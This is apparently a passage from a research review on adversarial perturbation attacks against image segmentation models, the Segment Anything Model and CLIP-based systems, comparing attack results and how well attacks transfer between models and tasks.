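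To find the most sensitive places, one attack divided the road and buildings into patches and penalised the size of the perturbation in each, which drove the perturbation to zero across whole patches. Even when perturbing only 5% of the allowed area, the attack mislabelled 44% of the target pixels on PSANet, compared with 1% on FCN. A single patch covering 2.3% of each image, placed at the centre, changed the labels of 60% of all pixels on PSANet, 11% on PSPNet and 4% on FCN, where the damage barely extended beyond the patch.

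These are all white-box results, but they limit what a transfer attack could achieve. At a distance of 100 pixels, even an attacker with full access to FCN failed to make it mislabel any pixels. A perturbation made on PSANet and placed that far away is therefore very unlikely to work on FCN within the same budget, even though the two models share a backbone. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim model gathers context has good reason to perturb the object itself or its immediate surroundings.

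### The Segment Anything Model

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever object a user marks with a click or a box. It doesn't give the object a class label, so an attack has to corrupt the outline instead. The outline also depends on the user's prompt, so a perturbation that works for one click may fail for another click on the same object.

Jia and colleagues used a PSPNet with ResNet-50 to perturb VOC photographs, then tested the perturbed images on SAM. Adding TranSegPGD's weights to MI-FGSM and two related attacks lowered SAM's mIoU more than each attack did alone. This suggests that ordinary segmentation models can serve as surrogates for SAM. It is weaker evidence about which regions to target, because the weights depend on how far each pixel's output has moved and not on where the object is.

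*DarkSAM* (2024) aims to make SAM segment nothing. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) looks for universal perturbations (the same for every image) that work on SAM's successor, SAM 2, across different prompts. A fair test of which regions to target on SAM would need the same controls as a test on classifiers, and several prompts for each object.

### Transfer between tasks

Many newer vision systems are built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so an attack on one might also work on the others. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the Task Gap*, using CLIP and DenseCLIP, a detector fine-tuned from CLIP. Both models had a ResNet-50 image encoder, and the perturbation budget was 8/255. The researchers measured CLIP's performance by recall, the percentage of images for which it ranks the correct caption first.

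| Perturbation made on | DenseCLIP, mAP | CLIP, recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 46.2 |
| CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1 |
| DenseCLIP | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| Both, with a joint loss | 0.0 | 39.1 |
| DenseCLIP, then CLIP | 5.1 | 0.2 |

Transfer was weak in both directions. In this test, the attack on CLIP lowered the detector's score by 15%, while the attack on the detector lowered CLIP's by 9%. This goes against Liu and colleagues' claim that attacks made on detailed tasks such as detection transfer better. Their method, in the last row, uses 6 of the 8 levels on DenseCLIP and then 2 on CLIP. It damages both models, but it uses gradients from both, so the result doesn't show transfer to an unseen model.

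They also attacked ZegCLIP, a segmentation model derived from CLIP, but only with this combined method. It lowered ZegCLIP's mIoU by 75% and CLIP's recall by 92%, which shows that a single perturbation can fool both models. It doesn't show whether a perturbation made using only one of the models would transfer to the other.

Cai and colleagues similarly found that targeted attacks on detectors had little effect on a segmentation model, and that those on segmentation models had almost none on a detector. When the ensemble contained both kinds of model, a single perturbation with a budget of 10/255 had a success rate of 60% to 70% on a detector and a segmentation model outside the ensemble. For segmentation, this rate is the share of pixels in the target region that took the chosen label. The attack also adjusted its weights using the victim models' outputs, so part of that success came from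 queries.
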